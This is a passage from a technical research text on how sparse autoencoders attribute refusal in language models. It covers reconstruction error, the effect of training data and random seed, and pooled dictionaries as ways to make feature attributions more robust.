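Feature-level attribution misses any cause of refusal in the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, because patching features leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. Whatever $\varepsilon$ contributes to refusal is present in both the patched and unpatched runs, so comparing them cannot attribute it to any feature, even if the patch covers the whole dictionary.

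Suppose copying a refused request's whole activation into an answered request raises the log-odds of refusal by 10. Copying all the feature values accounts for 6, and copying the error accounts for 4. If the top feature contributes 3, it accounts for half of the features' effect but only 30% of the total.

The split between features and error depends on the SAE. Yeo and colleagues' check suggests that further training on conversations moves part of the refusal direction out of the error and into the features. The share of variance explained does not reliably indicate how much of the refusal signal is missing, since Kissane and colleagues' two SAEs differed by only 6 percentage points on this measure on chat data. A more direct test is to copy only the error from the refused request to the answered one and report its effect beside those of the features.

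Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behaviour suppressed by holding certain features fixed could return while those features stayed fixed, mostly through the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

### Repeating an attribution with other SAEs

A careful study would repeat its attribution with an SAE trained on conversations, because training data has the best-documented effect on how SAEs represent refusal. Newer releases, such as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, offer more SAEs to choose from, but researchers should check which model and what text each one was trained on, since an SAE for a chat model may not have been trained on any conversations.

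Public releases are less useful for testing the effect of the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers may have to train their own SAEs, which is practical for a small model. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training with five seeds at one layer would take about 60 GPU-hours.

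The study should also use at least two dictionary sizes and several layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features generally become more stable with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Features from early layers therefore need the check most, including the layer 5 features that Lee, Breck and Arditi used to make Gemma refuse.

McCann found that many features can share a label, so matching labels do not show that two SAEs have learned the same feature. A better test is to compare the features' decoder vectors and their effects on refusal for the same prompts. If no single feature matches, the researcher can patch the group of related features from each SAE and compare the joint effects.

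Another option is to build one dictionary from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. An attribution based on it should depend less on the seed, but if all the runs trained on web text, the pooled dictionary could still lack a feature for harmful requests.
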